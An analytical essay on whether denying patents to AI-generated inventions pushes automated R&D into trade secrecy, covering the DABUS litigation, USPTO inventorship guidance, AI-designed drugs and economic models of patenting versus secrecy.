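# Whether denying patents for AI-generated inventions pushes automated R&D into secrecy

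## The argument and the terms it uses

A patent gives the owner of an invention the right to stop others from making, using or selling it for a limited time. Most patent systems grant one only if a human made the invention. This human-inventor rule mattered little while people did all the inventing. AI systems now do some of the research and development (R&D) in fields such as drug discovery and materials science, and some of the resulting inventions may have no human inventor. Lawyers who object to the rule, and some economists, expect the owners of such inventions to keep them secret. A further worry is that this secrecy would make AI harder to oversee, because the public and perhaps regulators would no longer see what firms' automated research can do.

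### Patents and trade secrets

Lawyers describe a patent as a bargain. According to the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) in *Trade Secret Policy*, the inventor provides a "detailed and enabling disclosure" in exchange for a time-limited right to exclude others. "Enabling" is a legal standard, fairly demanding on paper, which requires that a skilled person in the field be able to make and use the invention from the description. The right generally lasts up to 20 years, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* on trade secrets from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. It also binds rivals who come up with the same invention independently and in good faith.

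A patent application's description usually becomes public before the patent is granted. Under the US rule, which FindLaw reproduces, the USPTO publishes an application 18 months after the earliest filing date, and WIPO gives the same interval as the general practice. The USPTO does not publish applications that are no longer pending or that are under a secrecy order, which the government can impose on security grounds. An applicant can also opt out by certifying, in wording that the USPTO manual prescribes, that no application for the same invention will be filed in a country that publishes at 18 months. A firm that wants only US protection can therefore keep its application confidential until the patent issues, and if it abandons the application before then, the invention stays private.

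A trade secret needs no application. The United States Code's *Definitions* (2021) cover almost any kind of business, scientific or technical information, on two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because others do not know it and could not readily find it out by proper means. According to WIPO's guide to trade secrets, a formula, source code or even a record of failed experiments can qualify. Protection starts at once and has no end date, which is how the Coca-Cola formula has stayed protected for so long.

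Trade secret protection is also easy to lose. The law punishes theft, bribery and breach of confidence, but it expressly permits reverse engineering (taking a product apart to see how it works) and independent rediscovery. A rival that develops the same process through its own research may use it and even patent it. Secrecy therefore suits a manufacturing process, which stays inside the factory, much better than a product that anyone can buy and take apart.

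In *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Sprankling asks whether information is "readily ascertainable" if a rival's AI system could produce it from a similar prompt. Courts have not yet addressed this question. If they come to measure ease of discovery by what AI can do, some AI-generated information would not qualify as a trade secret. One of his examples is a customer list that once would have taken hundreds of hours of cold calls to compile. The owner could still keep the list private, but might be unable to sue someone who took it.

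### AI-generated and AI-assisted inventions

Whether the human-inventor rule prevents a patent depends on who conceived the invention. In US law, conception means forming in the mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention, so that carrying it out takes only ordinary skill. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Patent Law* (2026) explains that whoever had the idea is the inventor, even if someone else builds the device.

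Suppose an engineer works out that a spiral groove in a pump's housing would stop the bearing from overheating. She has an AI system simulate the design and draw up the parts. This is an AI-assisted invention, and she can patent it because she conceived it and used the AI as a tool.

Suppose a chemical firm instructs an AI system to find a cheaper way of making a solvent. The system selects a catalyst that nobody has tried, runs the tests in a robotic laboratory and writes up a working process. The staff first learn of the idea from the write-up. This is an AI-generated invention, and nobody at the firm could truthfully sign the oath that US law requires of an inventor.

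Many real projects will fall between the pump and the solvent. Writers also use the labels differently. Sprankling counts information as "AI-assisted" when it comes from a specialised system, such as the one MIT scientists used to search 61,000 molecules and find the antibiotic halicin. The inventor rule depends on whether a person conceived the result, not on the kind of system used. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman (2023) make much the same distinction in *AI-Generated Inventions*, but add that the falling cost of inventing may matter more to the economics of innovation than the machine's autonomy.

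### Who expects more secrecy

A well-known statement of the prediction comes from a lawsuit. Stephen Thaler, who develops AI systems, applied in 2019 for US patents on two inventions and named his system DABUS as the sole inventor. The USPTO refused, and Thaler sued. In *Plaintiff-Appellant Stephen Thaler’s Reply Brief*, his lawyer, Abbott (2022), told the appeals court that accepting the true source of an invention as its inventor would encourage "disclosure of inventions that might otherwise be kept as trade secrets". Lessig, Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues (2023) made the same argument in *Brief of Amici Curiae* when Thaler asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. They argued that without patents, the people who control inventive AI systems have less reason to share the technical knowledge behind the inventions.

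Writing for the appeals court in *Thaler v. Vidal*, Judge Stark (2022) called Thaler's policy arguments "speculative" and found no basis for them in the statute or the record. The court decided the case on the ordinary meaning of the word "individual", and the Supreme Court declined to review it. "Speculative" is a fair word for a prediction the record doesn't support. But the ruling is not evidence against the prediction, because the court only had to interpret a statute.

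Patent attorneys have meanwhile turned the idea into advice. Fox Rothschild's *AI-Generated Inventions*, a law firm's guide for applicants, suggests considering a trade secret when human conception is hard to establish. Wolf Greenfield, another firm, thinks secrecy may be the better protection for inventions with no human inventor, and Finnegan points out that a trade secret doesn't require deciding who the inventor was. Such advice probably makes secrecy more likely, but it doesn't show how many clients have followed it. Among economists, de Rassenfosse and colleagues expect that owners would keep many unprotected inventions secret and that this would severely limit their spread. That prediction is part of a wider case for allowing patents on these inventions.

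### Five premises

Lessig and colleagues were arguing about innovation and competition. It takes some further steps to turn their prediction into a worry about the oversight of AI, and the whole argument then has five premises:

1. The human-inventor rule denies valid patents to a substantial class of inventions.
2. Owners who cannot get a patent choose secrecy over open sale, publication or abandonment.
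3. The patents would have disclosed useful information.
4. That information would have shown gains in what AI can do.
5. Oversight needs that information and has no better source for it.

The argument works only if all five premises hold, and they concern different things: a legal rule, the behaviour of firms, the quality of patent documents, what those documents reveal about AI, and the needs of regulators. Someone who thought each premise 70% likely, given the ones before it, should put the probability that all five hold at about 17%. Most of the premises are also matters of degree. A "substantial class", for example, might mean a tenth of a field's inventions or most of them.

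Two law professors doubt that the rule keeps many AI-generated inventions out of the patent office. Crouch (2025), in *USPTO's "Don't Ask, Don't Tell" Policy*, argues that under the USPTO's November 2025 guidance, the office presumes a human inventor as long as a natural person will sign the oath, and that someone always will. In PC Mag's *US Patent Office* (2025), Mark Lemley of Stanford says he suspects that applicants will lie about who made AI-generated inventions and that the office will let them. He expects those patents to be vulnerable if their owners try to enforce them in court.

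An invalid patent adds much more to public knowledge than no patent, because its description is published even if a court would strike the patent down. If Lemley is right, the rule denies owners a valid patent, but the inventions are still disclosed. How often this happens depends on how many firms will name a doubtful inventor under oath. Lessig and colleagues cite Siemens, which in 2019 could not identify a human inventor for several AI-generated inventions it wanted to patent.

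Instead of keeping an unpatented invention secret, a firm can sell the product and count on being first to market, publish the invention so that nobody else can patent it, or drop it. De Rassenfosse and colleagues note that secrecy offers no protection where reverse engineering is easy, and give drugs as a notable example. To warn that inventions may be abandoned, they cite the patents that US federal agencies held around 1980. Companies had licensed fewer than 5% of some 28,000, and many valuable inventions went unused. A firm might also choose not to use AI to invent the product in the first place, which would leave no AI-generated invention to keep secret. Lessig and colleagues report that Corey Salsberg, a Novartis vice president, predicts companies will not use AI to create pharmaceutical products that they would then be unable to patent.

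Pooley (2013), writing in *Trade Secrets* as a deputy director general of WIPO, observed that secrecy is already the most common form of protection that businesses use. If a firm would have kept its solvent process secret under any patent law, the human-inventor rule did not cause that secrecy. The argument therefore applies only to inventions that firms would otherwise have tried to patent.

It is uncertain what readers would have learned from those filings. De Rassenfosse and colleagues acknowledge a continuing debate over how much helpful information patents contain, despite the enablement standard. According to WIPO, firms also often patent an invention but keep the know-how for exploiting it commercially as a trade secret.

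A patent may also describe a catalyst in detail and reveal nothing about the AI system that found it. Inventors do not have to disclose their use of AI to the patent office, according to de Rassenfosse and colleagues. Lessig and colleagues likewise complain that the application has no place to mention AI, and that the USPTO has already granted patents on AI-generated inventions without realising that AI had a role. If the solvent firm named its research director as inventor and got its patent, a reader would learn the temperatures and the yields, but nothing about the weekend, the absence of any human idea or the number of failed attempts. So the rule could push a good deal of useful chemistry into secrecy while depriving the public of little knowledge about AI.

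### Secrecy towards the public and towards regulators

Information can be secret from competitors and open to an official. Trade secret law has never required absolute secrecy, and according to WIPO's guide, information that a company shares under a confidentiality agreement remains legally secret. Drug approval already depends on a similar arrangement. Governments require companies to submit test data before a new medicine goes on sale, so a regulator may hold a full file on a drug that rivals know very little about. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) has a provision specifically for test data that companies have not made public.

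Public visibility is what anyone can learn from published sources such as patents, papers, product documents and company announcements. Confidential access is what a regulator or an outside evaluator learns on condition of not sharing it. A move from patents to trade secrets directly reduces public visibility but need not affect confidential access. A government with the legal power to demand a laboratory's records can do so whether or not the laboratory files patents. Patent applications under secrecy orders are a small example within the patent system itself, since officials can read them and the public cannot.

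Confidential access is only a partial substitute, though. Academic researchers, journalists and governments with no authority over the firm usually have only the public record. An evaluator that works by agreement with a company sees what the company has agreed to show. Sprankling would entitle an employee, a lawyer or another knowledgeable person to reveal a trade secret, but only where human health and safety require it. Even a regulator with full legal powers needs some reason to suspect that a laboratory's AI system can do something new before it requests the file, and a published patent could provide that reason.

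## What the human-inventor rule excludes

The secrecy argument assumes that the human-inventor rule denies valid patents to a substantial class of inventions. Stephen Thaler has tested the rule more often than anyone, by telling patent offices around the world that his AI system, DABUS, was the inventor. His defeats settled for most of the world that a machine can't be an inventor, but they resolved much less about the more common situation, in which a firm relies heavily on an AI system and names a chemist as the inventor.

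### The DABUS cases

Thaler's two US applications of July 2019 described a flashing light for emergencies (the "Neural Flame") and a food or drink container (the "Fractal Container"). He wrote that artificial intelligence had generated the invention where the inventor's last name should go. He also submitted a statement on behalf of DABUS, the AI system, in place of the inventor's oath, and a document purporting to transfer the system's rights to himself. The USPTO replied that a machine does not qualify as an inventor and treated the applications as incomplete.

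On appeal, Judge Stark started from the Patent Act, which since 2011 has defined an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter of the invention. The Act doesn't define "individual", but the Supreme Court had already held that in a statute the word means a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise. Stark found no such indication. Other parts of the Act also suggested to him that an inventor must be human, since it refers to an inventor as "himself or herself", never "itself", and requires the inventor to swear to a belief. Thaler pointed to a section under which "whoever" invents something may obtain a patent. Stark answered that this section is subject to the Act's other conditions, including its definition of an inventor.

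The USPTO never disputed Thaler's account of how the inventions came about, so the court assumed that DABUS had conceived them. Judge Stark also noted that the case didn't address whether people can patent what they invent with AI assistance. *Thaler v. Vidal* therefore rules out a machine as the named inventor, but it gives no test for deciding whether a machine or a person conceived an invention.

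Thaler's British applications failed for much the same reason. In *Thaler (Appellant) v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks (Respondent)* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that an inventor must be a natural person and that owning a machine does not give someone the right to patent its output. Lord Kitchin added that Thaler had never claimed to be the inventor, using DABUS as a sophisticated tool, and that the outcome "might well have been different" if he had. ITPro's *AI cannot be the inventor of patents, UK court rules* reports that Lord Justice Birss, in the court below, said none of these problems would have arisen if Thaler "was not such an obsessive" and had named himself as the inventor.

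Two days after the Supreme Court's ruling, Thaler filed a form naming himself as the inventor on a related application, while still stating that DABUS had conceived the invention autonomously. In *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales found his claim "obviously defective" because his own paperwork contradicted it. The judge accepted that an applicant who had not mentioned the AI would have met no objection. The patent office's lawyer had told the Supreme Court that the office would have accepted a form with Thaler's name on it, since it does not investigate who really invented something. In November 2025, in a second judgment of the same name, the High Court refused permission to appeal, though Thaler could still ask the Court of Appeal.

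*No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025), a post on the patent law blog IPKat, describes Thaler as apparently the victim of his own honesty and says other applicants are "certainly" naming people as the inventors of things that AI created. That is plausible, but the post gives no figures, and applicants who do this have good reason not to disclose it.

Most other countries have reached the same result as the United States and Britain. The Congressional Research Service lists refusals by the European Patent Office's Board of Appeal and by appellate courts in Australia and New Zealand. A single Australian judge had accepted DABUS as an inventor, but the full Federal Court soon overturned the decision. In Japan, the Tokyo District Court (May 2024) and the Intellectual Property High Court (January 2025) both held that only a natural person can be an inventor. South Africa granted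 Thaler a patent, but IPKat explains that the country's patent office does not examine claims about inventorship in international applications, so the grant shows little about what South African law allows. *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions* (Singh, Sareen and Joshi, September 2026) still described the United States, the European Union and India as requiring a natural person.

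Courts in Germany and Switzerland let Thaler name himself as inventor, according to the High Court of England and Wales, which summarised both rulings. In June 2024, Germany's Federal Supreme Court accepted a form that named him as inventor and added that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. It rejected a form that described the same facts by saying DABUS had created the invention, since this cast doubt on his own claim. In June 2025, the Swiss Federal Administrative Court went further and held that Thaler was an inventor because he had supplied DABUS with data and training and had recognised its product as an invention. On the Swiss approach, very few AI-generated inventions would lack a human inventor, because somebody nearly always trains the system or notices that the result is useful.

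### From a significant contribution to complete conception

In the United States, *Thaler v. Vidal* left the USPTO to decide how to treat a person who had worked with an AI system. The USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) borrowed a test from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 case about which of several people deserve to be joint inventors. Under the Pannu test, each of them must:

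- contribute in a significant way to conceiving the invention or putting it into practice;
- make a contribution that is "not insignificant in quality" when measured against the whole invention;
- do more than explain well-known concepts or the state of the art to the real inventors.

Someone who fails any part of the test is not an inventor. The USPTO extended the test to a person working alone with AI, in effect asking whether that person would have qualified as a co-inventor if the AI had been a human colleague. The size of the AI's contribution didn't matter. The Congressional Research Service notes that a patent could issue even where a human who made the AI's contribution would have been a co-inventor. But at least one person had to pass the test for every claim in the patent. Claims are the numbered statements that define what the owner can stop others from doing.

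The guidance included principles for hard cases. Presenting a problem to an AI system might not make someone an inventor, but writing a prompt to draw out a particular solution could. Merely recognising that an output was valuable was not necessarily enough. Someone who changed the output significantly might qualify, as might someone who ran a successful experiment with it in some situations. Designing or training a system for a specific problem could count as a contribution to what it later produced, but simply owning or overseeing the system could not.

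Under these principles, the engineer who thought of the spiral groove for her pump is plainly an inventor. The solvent firm has a much weaker case, because its staff set a goal, owned the equipment and read the write-up. The USPTO told examiners to presume that the named inventors were correct, but also to look at the file and any outside evidence, and to reject a claim if no person had contributed significantly to it. It also warned that an applicant couldn't repair such a claim by naming someone new, because nobody would be eligible.

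In November 2025 the USPTO withdrew all of its earlier guidance on AI-assisted inventions. The *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) describes AI systems as instruments, comparable to laboratory equipment or a research database. The office reasoned that a machine can't be a joint inventor, so the Pannu test for joint inventorship doesn't apply to a person working alone with AI. The only question is whether that person conceived the invention. The test still applies among the people on a team.

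The USPTO kept the ordinary legal standard for conception. The inventor's idea has to cover every element of the claim, and a general goal or research plan is not enough. The inventor must also be able to describe the invention in detail, since otherwise there is no objective way to prove that they had the complete idea.

Read literally, the 2025 guidance is stricter than the 2024 guidance it replaced. A researcher could previously supply a significant part of the idea and let a machine supply the rest, but now must come up with the whole idea unless a human colleague supplies the rest. In practice, the change probably makes patents easier to get. The USPTO still presumes that the named inventors are correct and tells examiners to reject applications that list an AI system, but it no longer tells them to look for evidence that no person contributed enough. An applicant whose foreign application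 names both a person and a machine can leave the machine off the American one.

The guidance also doesn't settle whether a person can conceive an invention by reading about it in a machine's output. After an hour with the write-up, the solvent firm's research director could describe the catalyst and every step of the process. If the write-up had come from a colleague, she would not be the inventor, because she would have learned the idea from someone who already had it. The USPTO allows that AI systems may "generate ideas" while remaining tools of the person who conceived the invention, but it doesn't explain what follows if the idea the AI generated was the complete invention. The Congressional Research Service similarly says that the 2025 approach is simpler but arguably less clear where AI supplies some or all of the core idea.

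### Two drugs with uncertain inventors

The antibiotic DN1 shows why this gap matters. In 2025 a team led by Aarti Krishnan reported in *Cell* designing new antibiotics with generative deep-learning models, without giving the models any chemical fragments to start from. The models generated nearly 30 million candidate structures. The team filtered these against criteria fixed in advance, which left 22 compounds to synthesize and test. One of them, DN1, was strongly active against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of serious infections. No researcher knew DN1's structure before the model generated it.

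A claim to the molecule itself is usually the most valuable one a drug developer can make. If the team had applied for a patent on the molecule, it would have had a decent argument for human inventorship under the 2024 guidance. Asking for an antibiotic only poses a problem, but adapting a model to that problem and setting the selection criteria might be significant contributions. The experiments would also help, because in unpredictable fields such as chemistry, courts sometimes hold that nobody has conceived a compound until someone has made it successfully.

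Under the 2025 guidance, the team must show that at least one member had the complete idea of DN1. Older disputes between human chemists support different conclusions about whether anyone did. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr*, a case about the HIV drug AZT, government scientists who confirmed that the drug was active against the virus were not inventors, because the company's researchers had already thought of using it. In *MacMillan v. Moffett* (1970), the chemist who first confirmed that a compound was active was also not its inventor, because another chemist had already conceived the structure. But in *Bergendahl v. Sasai* (2016), the USPTO's appeal board held that a researcher who had picked out the active compound from several was an inventor, because nobody had conceived it before.

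Which precedent fits DN1 depends on whether the model's output counts as an earlier conception. If conception can only happen in a human mind, then nobody had conceived DN1 until a researcher singled it out, and that researcher looks like the winner in *Bergendahl*. If a court considers where the idea came from, the researchers only confirmed what the model had already proposed, and the molecule has no inventor. Both readings are defensible, but only the first, which gives less weight to the model's contribution, saves the patent.

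People gave the search for rentosertib more direction. Insilico Medicine used AI to identify the protein TNIK as a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and then to design rentosertib, a molecule that blocks TNIK. Its researchers told the system which regions of TNIK the molecule should bind to. The system optimised its candidates for binding strength, novelty and the properties that medicinal chemists look for, and people synthesised and tested them.

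The 2024 guidance gave a reason to treat the two drugs differently. Choosing a binding site and setting constraints comes close to constructing a prompt "to elicit a particular solution", so Insilico's researchers would have had a stronger case for inventorship than a team that asked only for something that kills bacteria. The 2025 wording makes those choices matter less. A claim to rentosertib covers a particular structure, and researchers can know where a molecule has to bind without knowing which molecule will bind there. If the system supplied that structure, the researchers face the same difficulty as the DN1 team.

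Both drugs may still have human inventors. Evidence of inventorship includes testimony and laboratory notebooks as well as published papers, and a chemist who altered a candidate in an important way may well have conceived the final version. Applicants can also leave the machine's contribution out of the claims. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, advise them to match every claimed feature to something a person conceived and to keep records of the match. For a drug, this might mean claiming a formulation or dosing schedule that the staff devised. Such a patent is worth having, but it may not stop a rival from selling the same molecule in another form.

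A search for new uses of existing drugs provides an easier case, because a person can plausibly claim to have had the whole idea. Researchers studying a form of Castleman's disease, a rare disorder of the lymph nodes, identified a signalling protein called TNF as a promising target. In parallel, an AI system scored approved drugs against diseases and ranked adalimumab highest for this one. Adalimumab is a well-known TNF blocker, so a specialist who had chosen that target could have named the drug without the AI's help.

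### Filing is easy and correction may be impossible

Very little at the patent office would stop any of these teams from filing, and not everyone who signs for a doubtful invention would be lying. The signer of the US oath states that he or she "believes himself or herself to be the original inventor", and a researcher who spent a year building and steering a model may sincerely believe it, especially while the law is unclear. Mark Lemley expects outright misstatement too. According to PC Mag, he thinks the USPTO is wrong to suppose that disregarding the machine's part in conception makes the problem disappear.

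The problem could return when the owner sues a competitor for infringement. The competitor can challenge the patent's validity in its defense and demand the owner's internal records. In an AI-driven project, these may include every prompt and output with its timestamp, which may show when the winning structure first appeared and whether any person had thought of it. USPTO guidance wouldn't protect the owner, because it doesn't bind the courts. However, US courts presume that an issued patent is valid, and a challenger needs clear and convincing evidence to show otherwise.

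Mistakes about inventors are usually fixable. Section 256 of the Patent Act lets the USPTO or a court add an inventor whom the applicant left out, and a patent survives if the error can be corrected this way. In an April 2026 case, Fortress Iron, which sells fences and railings, couldn't correct such an error in two patents because it couldn't find the missing inventor. Fortress had sued Digger Specialties over the patents, which concerned deck railings. Both sides agreed that the patents should also have named Hua-Ping Huang, who worked for a Chinese company and had contributed to the design.

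The appeals court held that Huang was entitled to notice and a chance to be heard before a court could add his name, as Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries April 8, 2026* (2026) explains. Without him the patents could not be corrected, so they were invalid. Bloomberg Law's *Inventorship Issue Dooms Railing Patents at Federal Circuit* (2026) quotes Judge Lourie's conclusion that a patent is invalid if it lists its inventors incorrectly and the law offers no way to correct it. Fortress Iron's *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2026) objects that the ruling gives every co-inventor a "de facto kill switch" over a patent, even one who has signed away all rights to it. Fortress also reported that it had since found Huang and asked the USPTO to add him.

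Huang could still be found and added as an inventor, but the law bars AI systems from being inventors. If a court decided that a patent was defective because an AI system had supplied the missing part of the idea, the owner could never correct the defect.

But *Fortress Iron* does not establish that such a patent is defective. The court requires a patent to list all of its inventors, and an AI system is not an inventor under the Act, so an owner could argue that leaving the system out omits nobody. A challenger would have to show instead that the people on the patent never had the complete idea. That is straightforward for the solvent process, where the staff conceived none of it, but much harder where a person contributed half of the idea and a machine the other half. *Thaler v. Vidal* did not decide such cases, so a court could treat the machine as a tool and the person as the sole inventor,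 or it could hold that half an idea is not a conception and invalidate the patent.

No US court seems to have decided whether a patent is invalid if it names a person as the inventor of a machine's idea. In the American DABUS litigation, the application named a machine as the inventor, and *Fortress Iron* concerned a patent that left out a human inventor. The Swiss court ruled that a person had contributed enough to an AI system's invention, but under a different statute. The judge in Thaler's 2025 British case declined to say what contribution would be sufficient. The risk to these patents is therefore inferred from older cases, and nobody can yet say how often a challenge would succeed.

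### A narrow ban and a wider risk

The rule is an outright ban only for applicants who tell the patent office that no human made the invention, as Thaler did, or who refuse to name someone they don't believe is the inventor. Siemens is the best-known example of the second group. A large company with careful lawyers may be more likely to act like Siemens than a start-up whose investors expect a patent, but there are no good figures on how many firms decline to file for this reason.

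For everyone else, the rule makes patents less reliable, though how much varies greatly between inventions. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten patents on AI-generated inventions will face a challenge over inventorship and that half of those challenges succeed. Owners would then lose 5% of these patents, and few firms would give up patenting over that. But competitors tend to challenge valuable patents, and makers of generic drugs routinely challenge those on profitable medicines. If a challenge to the molecule patent on a successful drug were nearly certain, the owner would have a nearly 50% chance of losing it. Investors may start to account for this risk before any court rules. Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, argues that valuations of AI-assisted inventions should include uncertainty about inventorship as a distinct risk.

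The ban is narrowed further by differences between countries' patent rules. A firm that can't truthfully name an inventor under US law might still obtain a patent in Switzerland, or in Germany with careful wording. If it files there, the description becomes public everywhere, so the firm can no longer keep the invention secret in the United States.

The premise is therefore weak as a claim about which inventions reach the patent office, but stronger as a claim about which patents would survive a lawsuit. How many would fail depends mainly on the question DN1 raises, which is whether a researcher can conceive a molecule by recognising it in a model's output. If so, the human-inventor rule excludes little beyond projects like the solvent firm's, in which no person took part in choosing the result. If the researcher must have thought of the structure independently, the rule excludes much of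 AI-driven drug design, because the software's purpose is to generate structures that nobody has thought of.

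## How a firm chooses between a patent and a secret

The human-inventor rule leaves some owners of AI-generated inventions with a doubtful patent and others with none. Whether they turn to secrecy depends largely on how long the secret would last. *The Choice between Formal and Informal Intellectual Property*, a 2014 review of the economic research by Hall, Helmers and colleagues, found that firms often rely on trade secret law for inventions they believe are patentable. The US Supreme Court had thought this possibility "remote indeed" in 1974. The review's examples include Kevlar, a high-strength fibre. In 2011 a US court held Kolon Industries liable to pay DuPont $919.9 million for the theft of 149 trade secrets about Kevlar's production.

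### A simple model

The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are round guesses rather than estimates.

Suppose an invention would earn the same profit every year forever if no rival could use it. Future profit is worth less than profit today, so it is discounted at a rate r, here 10% a year. The invention's permanent profit is the total value today of these profits. Both a patent and a secret let the owner collect a share of it.

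A patent excludes rivals for T years. The profit from those years makes up 1 − e^(−rT) of the permanent profit, which comes to 0.86 for a 20-year patent. The owner collects it only if the patent is valid and enforceable. If the chance of that is q, then:

Value of a patent = q(1 − e^(−rT))

A secret has no fixed end, but the owner may lose it at any time to a leak, reverse engineering or a rival's own research. With a constant loss rate of λ (lambda) a year, the chance that the secret survives for t years is e^(−λt). Multiplying each year's discounted profit by that chance and adding up all the years gives:

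Value of a secret = r/(r + λ)

The model assumes that a failed patent leaves its owner with nothing. This is nearly true once the patent office has published the application, because nobody can make the invention secret again. Sprankling gives this as a reason an inventor unsure how the USPTO will treat an AI-assisted invention might choose a trade secret from the start.

The table applies the two formulas to three inventions. A patent is "secure" if nobody disputes that a human made the invention, and "doubtful" if it may fail because an AI system seems to have made it.

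| Invention | Loss rate λ | Secret | Secure patent | Doubtful patent | Owner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent process used inside a factory | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.69 (q = 0.8) | 0.26 (q = 0.3) | Patent if secure, secrecy if doubtful |
| Drug sold openly | 2 | 0.05 | 0.69 (q = 0.8) | 0.26 (q = 0.3) | Patent in both cases |
| Method of training AI models | 1 | 0.09 | 0.04 (q = 0.05) | 0.02 (q = 0.02) | Secrecy in both cases |

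The solvent firm can expect its secret to last ten years. It prefers secrecy once q falls below about 0.58, so a small legal risk wouldn't stop it from filing for a patent. If inventorship disputes invalidated 5% of patents like this one, q would fall only from 0.8 to 0.76. If they invalidated 50%, q would fall to 0.4 and secrecy would be clearly better.

The drug company has no such alternative. A rival's chemists could identify the molecule from a tablet, so the secret would last about six months, and even a doubtful patent is worth five times as much. With no chance of a patent (q = 0), the company might not develop the drug at all. De Rassenfosse and colleagues distinguish the cost of inventing, which AI may bring close to zero, from the cost of bringing a product to market, which for a drug includes testing it for safety and efficacy. If those costs came to 20% of the permanent profit,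 a patent worth 0.26 would cover them and a head start worth 0.05 would not. (Some drug regulators grant a period of exclusivity of their own, which the model ignores.)

A patent on a training method is hard to enforce, whether a person or an AI invented it, because rivals would use the method inside their own data centres, where the patent owner can't see it. A firm that keeps the method secret may stay ahead for only a year or so, because researchers change jobs and competitors run similar experiments. But that head start is worth more than a patent the firm can't enforce, so allowing AI systems to be inventors wouldn't change its decision.

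A fall in q from 0.8 to 0.3 changes the decision only for inventions that would stay secret for an average of about 3.5 to 22 years. Under any inventor rule, firms would choose secrecy for inventions that would stay secret longer, and would patent those that rivals could uncover sooner. The human-inventor rule could push the inventions in between into secrecy, and many of these are probably manufacturing processes.

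### Partial disclosure and signals to rivals

A firm also decides how much to reveal. Anton and Yao's *Little patents and big secrets* (2004) models a firm that has found a cheaper way of making something and is the only one that knows how much cheaper it is. The firm chooses whether to patent the process and how much of its know-how to publish. A competitor then either copies what the firm has published, at the risk of paying damages, or stays with the old process. Publishing helps the competitor, but it also helps the inventor, because a competitor that learns it faces a low-cost producer will plan to produce less.

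How much the inventor patents and discloses depends on the size of the improvement. If the improvement saves little, copying it isn't worth the risk of a lawsuit for a competitor, so the inventor can safely patent the process and publish everything. With a medium-sized improvement, the inventor patents but holds some know-how back. The competitor copies what the patent discloses, and the damages it expects to pay work like a royalty. If the improvement is large and patents are weak, the inventor doesn't patent and relies mainly on secrecy.

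In Anton and Yao's model, weak patents drive the most important inventions into secrecy. The human-inventor rule weakens patents, so this would be bad news for anyone who wants to follow AI-driven research. But the model assumes that the competitor does no research of its own. Hall and colleagues describe a later model by Malte Mosel in which both firms do research and filing costs money. In that model, firms don't patent small inventions but always patent large ones, for fear that the other firm will file first. Hall and colleagues think that this fits reality much better. They also cite a 1999 survey of Canadian manufacturers, in which firms whose innovations were new to the world relied more on patents than on secrecy. Anton and Yao's result is more convincing for a firm so far ahead that no rival is close to the same discovery.

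Such a firm also has reason to keep its inventions secret because publishing them would help its rivals catch up. In a model by Cédric Schneider, which Hall and colleagues also review, secrecy makes sense if the leader can produce follow-up inventions much faster than its competitor. A company whose AI system produces a steady stream of improvements could be in that position if its rivals still rely on human researchers.

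Competitors can learn something from the decision to file itself. Horstmann, MacDonald and Slivinski (1985), in *Patents as Information Transfer Mechanisms*, study an inventor who knows more than its competitors about the profits open to them, and whose patent may not rule out profitable imitation. In Anton and Yao's summary, the inventor patents only some of the time, and a competitor stays out of the market when the inventor patents and imitates when it doesn't. So some inventions would go unpatented even if nobody doubted who invented them.

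A firm may also file for a patent as a signal. In *Patents, Invalidity, and the Strategic Transmission of Enabling Information*, Anton and Yao argue that an inventor may gain from disclosure because it shows competitors how capable the inventor is, even though courts may invalidate many patents if someone challenges them. A firm that wants to impress rivals or investors with its AI-driven research might therefore file for a patent even if it doesn't expect to win in court.

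Many firms use patents and secrets together. Belleflamme (2020), in *Patents and/or secrets*, points out that inventors can often split an innovation into parts, such as a special ingredient and the production method that goes with it. Early makers of organic chemicals patented individual compounds but kept secret how they combined them, according to research by Ashish Arora that Hall and colleagues cite. The solvent firm could likewise patent a reactor its engineers designed and keep secret the catalyst the AI system chose. The firm would still appear in the patent statistics, but the patent would omit the most interesting part of the project.

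### What firms say

Most firms say that patents are not their main form of protection. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey of 1,478 R&D laboratories in US manufacturing about how firms protect the profits from their inventions. In most industries, firms emphasised secrecy and being first to market the most and patents the least. In Hall and colleagues' summary of the survey, patents scored 35% on importance for new products and 23% for new processes, while secrecy scored 51% for both. In a 2008 US government survey, 67% of firms that did R&D rated trade secrets as somewhat or very important, and 41% rated patents that highly.

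These averages conceal large differences between industries. In the early 1980s the economist Edwin Mansfield asked about a hundred US manufacturers what share of their inventions they would not have developed or launched without patent protection. Hall and colleagues report the answers:

- In pharmaceuticals and chemicals, patents were essential for 30% or more of inventions.
- In petroleum, machinery and fabricated metals, the share was about 10–20%.
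- In the other seven industries, which included electrical equipment, motor vehicles and textiles, firms showed no reliance on patents.

More recent figures show a similar divide. More than 60% of US firms that did R&D in basic chemicals applied for a patent in 2008, compared with less than 10% in food. A survey of about 1,300 American start-ups that year found that patents were vital to biotechnology companies, while software companies largely avoided them.

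Mansfield's results fit the drug example fairly well, since patents matter most in an industry whose products are easy to copy. They also suggest that, in drugs and chemicals, some of the harm from an unreliable patent would be inventions that nobody develops. But Mansfield asked only whether firms would have gone ahead without patents, so his survey can't show how the remaining 70% or so would divide between secrecy and open sale.

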